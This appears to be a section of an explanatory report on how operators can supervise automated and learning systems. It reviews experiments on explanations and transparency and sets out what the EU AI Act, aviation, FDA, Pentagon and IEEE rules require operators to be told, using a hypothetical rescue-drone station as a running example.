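Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, removed that difference. They asked 64 students in technical subjects to work out how a classifier used five variables, A to E, to predict a sixth. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related only to each other. Participants had 30 minutes to study ten cases. For each case, they could request any number of sets of counterfactuals, which showed small changes that would have reversed the prediction.

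The groups differed in who controlled the settings that determined whether, and how readily, each variable could change in the counterfactuals. The settings stayed fixed for one group, the software varied them at random for another, and participants in the third set them with sliders. Afterwards, participants said which variables mattered, predicted the outcome for new cases and chose the change most likely to reverse it.

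| | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Understanding, self-rated (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Participants with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings and found the work harder and more frustrating, but did not understand more. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. People with fixed settings, who had explored least, rated their own understanding highest. Kölmel and colleagues see this as consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a complicated mechanism better than they do. They suspect that the participants with sliders spent their effort on operating the tool, and often used it to simplify the problem by excluding variables.

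With about 21 people in each group, the difference of 0.3 points in tested understanding has a margin of error of about 0.9, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Scores were also high in every group, which left little room for improvement. Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the experiment tested whether the sliders helped but not whether counterfactuals did.

Kölmel and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found that sliders improved tested and self-rated understanding of a model that assessed student applications, though people took longer. Bove and colleagues found that an interactive display about insurance left people more satisfied but no better informed. In later work on loan applications, Bove's team found that showing several counterfactuals instead of one improved understanding, which suggests that people can gain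 more from extra examples than from extra controls.

### When the software does better alone

Liu and colleagues compared static and interactive explanations in 2021. According to Kölmel and colleagues, people with interactive explanations did not outperform the AI system alone, although for some models they rated its help more highly. Simple arithmetic can reconcile this finding with Mercado's results, which it seems to contradict.

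Suppose a system is right in a share *a* of cases, the operator accepts a share *H* of its right answers and rejects a share *R* of its wrong ones. If there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the team is correct in

*aH* + (1 − *a*)*R*

of cases. This is better than the system's own *a* only if the errors the operator corrects outnumber the right answers the operator spoils:

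(1 − *a*)*R* > *a*(1 − *H*)

In Mercado's experiment, the agent was right in five of eight missions (62.5%). Based on the rates in the earlier table, participants would have been correct in about 68% of missions with the basic display, 80% when it also showed reasoning, and 86% when it showed both reasoning and uncertainty. All three figures are higher than the agent's alone.

If the same people, with the same rates, supervised a system that is right 95% of the time, they would be correct in 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.81 ≈ 89% of cases even with the fullest display. They would do better by accepting everything. The break-even point is a system that is right about 70% of the time for the basic display, 84% with reasoning and 88% with uncertainty. Better explanations raise the level of reliability up to which a human check improves results, but a sufficiently accurate system will exceed that level.

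In practice, the rates would change. People who supervise a more reliable system tend to accept more of what it proposes, so they reject fewer correct proposals but let more errors through. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) studied how these three factors affect people's use of weather-forecasting software, in two experiments with 208 and 163 participants.

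The formula also counts every error equally, which is inappropriate for a rescue station. If a wrong rejection wastes ten minutes and a wrong acceptance leads to a death, an operator may be worth having even if they lower the share of correct decisions. A trial that reports only accuracy does not provide enough information to tell whether this is the case.

### Whether the operator can check the answer

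An operator can correct a system's errors only by knowing or seeing something that the system missed, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from whether the task allowed this. Mercado's participants had messages that the agent had not taken into account. In the game with armoured searches, people could look for gunmen themselves in the images from inside each building. Kölmel's students worked with variables deliberately named A to E so that knowledge of the world could neither help nor mislead them. They therefore could not use such knowledge to recognise an error, as doctors could when they read that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

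*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, describes a 2022 experiment that gave people information to check a system's advice without explaining the system. Ninety people recruited online acted as commanders deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed flight path. Others could first look at the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of these also had to answer questions about what they saw. After each participant decided, the software gave its own verdict and the participant could reconsider.

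Before hearing the software's verdict, people without the extra information reached the same verdict as the software in roughly 60% to 85% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% for people who had it. After hearing the verdict, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that people without the extra information tended to over-rely on the software, and that having it reduced this.

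The first half of that conclusion goes too far, because the software in the experiment was always right and no one had a chance to accept bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that agreement and performance are the same thing when the adviser is perfect. The experiment does show that people who saw the conditions around Mars reached the right decision on their own more often. Operators need that ability to catch a wrong recommendation, but testing whether they would catch one requires giving them some wrong recommendations.

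For the rescue station, this is a reason to give the operator information about the sea rather than about the policy. A map showing who reported each earlier find would let the operator judge the ferry lane directly.

Time also matters, because checking an explanation takes longer than reading it. Srivastava's participants had no time limit, and Kölmel's had half an hour for ten cases. Mercado's participants took no longer with the fuller displays, but participants in one of the route-planning experiments spent more time at each checkpoint when they had more information. Bhaskara noted that researchers had yet to test whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency. Chen and colleagues suggested that a hurried operator may need only the action and its projected outcome, but this was also untested at the time.

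### Professional operators and systems that change

Most participants in these experiments were not professional supervisors of the systems they judged. Srivastava's volunteers had no experience of planning Mars landings, whereas the researchers expected real mission staff to have a lot. Professionals might gain more from explanations because they can check them, or less because they already know what to look for.

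Some evidence comes from people who do the job. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships clear of collisions and groundings. The sample is small, but these navigators resemble the rescue operator much more than students or online volunteers do. A related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

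Evidence on changing systems is even scarcer. In the transparency experiments, researchers varied what the display showed but did not change how the software made its choices. In the Mars work, they had fixed every response in advance. The studies of model updates did change the system, but most of their participants were volunteers recruited online. Many of these studies also tested notices or clips about an update rather than a live display.

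The rescue station could not easily fill the gap from its own records. To detect a rise in correct rejection from 67% to 81%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, it would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.14² ≈ 150

wrong recommendations for each display. With three alarms a shift and one plan in five wrong, that takes 250 shifts per display, or 500 for a comparison of two. An operator who works 200 shifts a year would need two and a half years, and the engineers would have replaced the policy 500 times. The calculation also assumes that every decision is independent, which decisions by the same person are not, so the real number would be higher.

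Replaying archived alarms to several operators would be much faster. The engineers could switch from the old policy to the new one halfway through without saying so, and include some plans they know to be wrong. They could then compare how often operators reject those plans with and without a message about the change. They would have to choose the wrong plans from searches whose outcome does not depend on who was watching the water.

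## What laws and standards require operators to be told

The rescue station could replay archived alarms to test whether its operators can supervise one version of the policy. Safety authorities want similar evidence before a machine goes into service, but in both cases the system may change after the test.

### Approving a machine that keeps changing

Winfield, a professor of robotics, says in *Autonomous Systems and Safety* that established methods of safety assurance assume a certified system will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour, so its certificate no longer applies. He gives this as a very good reason why safety-critical systems such as aircraft autopilots do not learn. He adds that nobody can examine a neural network to find out why it made a decision. This is too strong, since heatmaps and sparse autoencoders reveal part of the answer, but they don't give a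 certifier a complete account.

A reader objected that systems need not learn in the field, because developers can collect data in service, train a new version, freeze it, test it and release it. Winfield agreed that this solves the learning problem but said the network remains opaque.

The rescue station freezes its policy each morning, but this works only if testing keeps up with retraining. If an assessment takes 30 days, the engineers will have trained 30 newer policies by the time the first one passes. Some regulators therefore require new tests after a change, and others approve a range of changes in advance.

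### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In the Act, "operator" is a collective term for these and other organisations. The person in the control room is instead one of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The rescue station is a deployer, and may also be the provider because its own engineers train the drones' policy.

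Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the law as revised in July 2026. The four articles that matter most here all concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | What the provider must do | What it covers about change |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give deployers instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight | Changes that the provider determined in advance |
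| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Overseers must be able to detect "unexpected performance" |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Systems that continue to learn must limit harmful feedback loops |
| 43 | Put the system through a conformity assessment before use | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change determined in advance does not |

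Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, providers write the instructions for the deploying organisation, and the article doesn't require anyone to pass them on to the control room. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the system's output only "where applicable", and information about the training data only "when appropriate". The training data information could help the rescue operator most, because the operator could learn from it that ferry passengers reported most of the finds near the lane. An introductory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the instructions should cover actions by the deployer that may influence the system's behaviour. At the station, this could include how staff record who reported a find.

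The European Commission's text of *Article 14* comes closer to what operators need. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require anyone to tell overseers what has changed since their last shift. But operators can recognise unexpected performance only if they know what to expect, so a court or regulator could reasonably interpret the article as including a duty to report important changes. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" also allows a narrower interpretation.

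It is also unclear how to check that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the rescue station has a stop button and a training manual, but only an experiment could show whether operators stop the drones when they should. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that responsibility for reducing automation bias is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. A provider can display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the deployer decides how many drones each operator has to watch.

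### Feedback loops and changes planned in advance

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The danger at the ferry lane fits this description almost exactly. Suppose 100 people drift into the lane and 100 drift elsewhere. The drones find 80% of the people in the area they search first and 40% of those in the area they search later. If they always start with the lane, they record 80 finds there and 40 elsewhere. The next policy then learns from data in which two-thirds of the finds are in the lane, although only half of the people were. The engineers could correct for this by recording where the drones searched as well as where they found someone. The article requires providers to control this feedback loop, but it does not require anyone to tell the operator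 that the loop exists.

Article 43 requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This clearly covers software that adjusts itself in service, but less clearly covers a new version that engineers train each night and release themselves.

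A provider can describe limits within which patterns may form, even if it cannot foresee the patterns themselves. The rescue engineers might declare that the drones' first search area can move anywhere within ten kilometres of the last known position. If the ferry lane is four kilometres away, starting there is within the declared limits and needs no new assessment. Station staff would learn from the instructions that the starting point may move, but not that it moved last night.

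The Act requires technical documentation to describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime and how each version relates to earlier ones. Providers keep this documentation for the authorities. They must also monitor systems in use, which a passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* describes as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers must inform deployers, where applicable, when they correct or withdraw a system that breaks the Act's rules, but this duty does not cover lawful changes in behaviour.

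According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, people have a separate right to ask the deployer to explain AI's role in certain decisions that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. A survivor whom the drones reached late might therefore be able to demand an explanation, but the right does not extend to the operator who watched the drones fly to the lane.

Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

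### Aviation rules and the six drones

The AI Act may not govern the drones. It leaves high-risk systems in many unmanned aircraft to aviation law, and Articles 13, 14, 15 and 43 do not apply to them directly. But the Act's list of sensitive uses includes software that dispatches emergency first response services or sets priorities for dispatching them. The program that chooses where the drones search could count, though the Act's examples are police, firefighters and medical aid. The station might then have to follow aviation law for the software that keeps a drone in the air and the AI Act for the software that decides where to send it.

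The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explanation as an operational need. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it asks for understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This addresses the rescue operator's problem more closely than the AI Act does, because a correct explanation that arrives after the drones have committed to the lane would not meet the standard. But the guidance covers models that developers freeze before approval, so it does not address systems that learn in service. It is also written for companies seeking approval and does not give operators a right to an explanation.

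### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to medical devices that contain AI. As Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* summarises it, a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without submitting a new application for each one. Other modifications may still require a new submission. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain, and the rescue station could write one along the same lines:

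- **Planned modifications:** Retraining may change the order in which the drones search, but not their minimum altitude or battery reserve.
- **Method:** Engineers replay 500 archived alarms each night and release the new policy only if it finds at least as many people as the old one.
- **Impact assessment:** The station considers what harm a worse search order could do and how staff would limit it.

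The ferry lane policy would probably pass, because the archive contains many finds near the lane. The station could also require engineers to brief the next shift of operators before using a new policy that changes the first search area in more than 25 of the 500 alarms. A habit that alters 60 plans would then trigger a briefing even if it improves the score.

The FDA's guidance also covers labelling, the written information that accompanies a device. A label can prepare a doctor for future updates, but she also needs to know which patients the updated device handles differently.

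### Weapons that commanders must understand

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It binds the department but does not cover unarmed platforms such as the rescue drones.

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive calls on designers to choose technology and data that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain. Those personnel could be engineers or auditors, so this provision does not guarantee that operators will receive an explanation. But the directive also requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and training that helps them understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

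The directive is stricter about change than the EU and FDA rules. If a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the system must go through testing and evaluation again to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. At the rescue station, this would mean a new round of tests every night. The tests would protect operators better against a dangerous update, but an updated policy can pass every safety test and still behave differently from the one they know.

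### From a manual to "what would you do if?"

Technical standards can be more specific about what an individual user should be told. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), also by Winfield, describes the aims of a project at the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards. The project started from the principle that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. It distinguished users, certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and wider society because each needs different information. For example, an investigator needs logs like those of an aircraft's flight recorder, while the user of a care robot should be able to ask "why did you just do that?" and get an answer they can understand.

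The resulting standard, IEEE 7001, grades transparency in levels that an assessor can test. For users, the lower levels involve documentation. Higher levels require the system to explain its latest action and, at still higher levels, to answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

| What the user can get | At the rescue station | After a nightly update |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A manual says that searches start at the last known position | The manual is wrong until someone rewrites it |
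| "Why did you do that?" | "Many earlier finds were near the ferry lane" | The answer may be true, but does not show that the behaviour is new |
| "What would you do if?" | The operator enters a daytime alarm near the lane and sees the planned route | The answer can reveal the new habit before any real alarm |

An operator can use the last row as a simple check for changes by entering the same ten alarms at the start of each shift and seeing whether any answer differs. Ten alarms cannot cover everything, and an operator who has never thought about ferries might not include an alarm with a ferry near the lane. Better test alarms could come from the engineers' larger replay.

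IEEE 7001 is voluntary. Under the AI Act, providers can be presumed to comply if they follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A high IEEE 7001 grade would not by itself give the rescue station that presumption.

### Whether the law should require understanding

The main argument for requiring that operators understand these systems is accountability. Endsley (2022), in *Comments on AI Framework*, told the US standards agency NIST that the people who oversee AI will have "ultimate responsibility and accountability" for decisions and actions associated with it. She called for real-time displays that support situation awareness, and for mechanisms and training that allow people to intervene effectively. If someone dies while four drones search the ferry lane, an inquiry may ask why the operator did not recall the drones. Blaming the operator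 would be unfair if nobody had told them that the drones' policy had changed.

According to MeriTalk, Joe Chapa, the US Air Force's director of innovation, argued in a December 2025 speech that trust in AI should rest on leadership, culture, guardrails and risk management rather than on technical transparency alone. He said that the mathematics of deep learning had become too complex for people to follow, and that requiring full explainability would rule out the generative AI tools "of the last five years or so". He also argued that leaders should accept more risk and take ownership of it.

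The rescue station shows the strength of this view. Its chief could order that two drones always start at the last known position. That rule would protect against a mistaken preference for the ferry lane even if nobody understood the drones' policy. It would also avoid relying on explanations, which in some experiments raised people's trust without telling them anything useful. The weakness is that nobody can write a rule against a pattern they haven't foreseen. A chief who accepts the risk of nightly retraining also needs to know how often the drones' behaviour changes and by how much.

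Chapa objects to *full* explainability, which Endsley did not demand. Most of what she asked for, such as the system's confidence and its next action, does not require tracing a decision through millions of weights. A notice of changed behaviour doesn't require it either, because engineers can produce one by comparing how two versions respond to the same alarms. A law could therefore require the notice without banning opaque models. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large a change must be to require a notice, and who is responsible if the comparison misses one.
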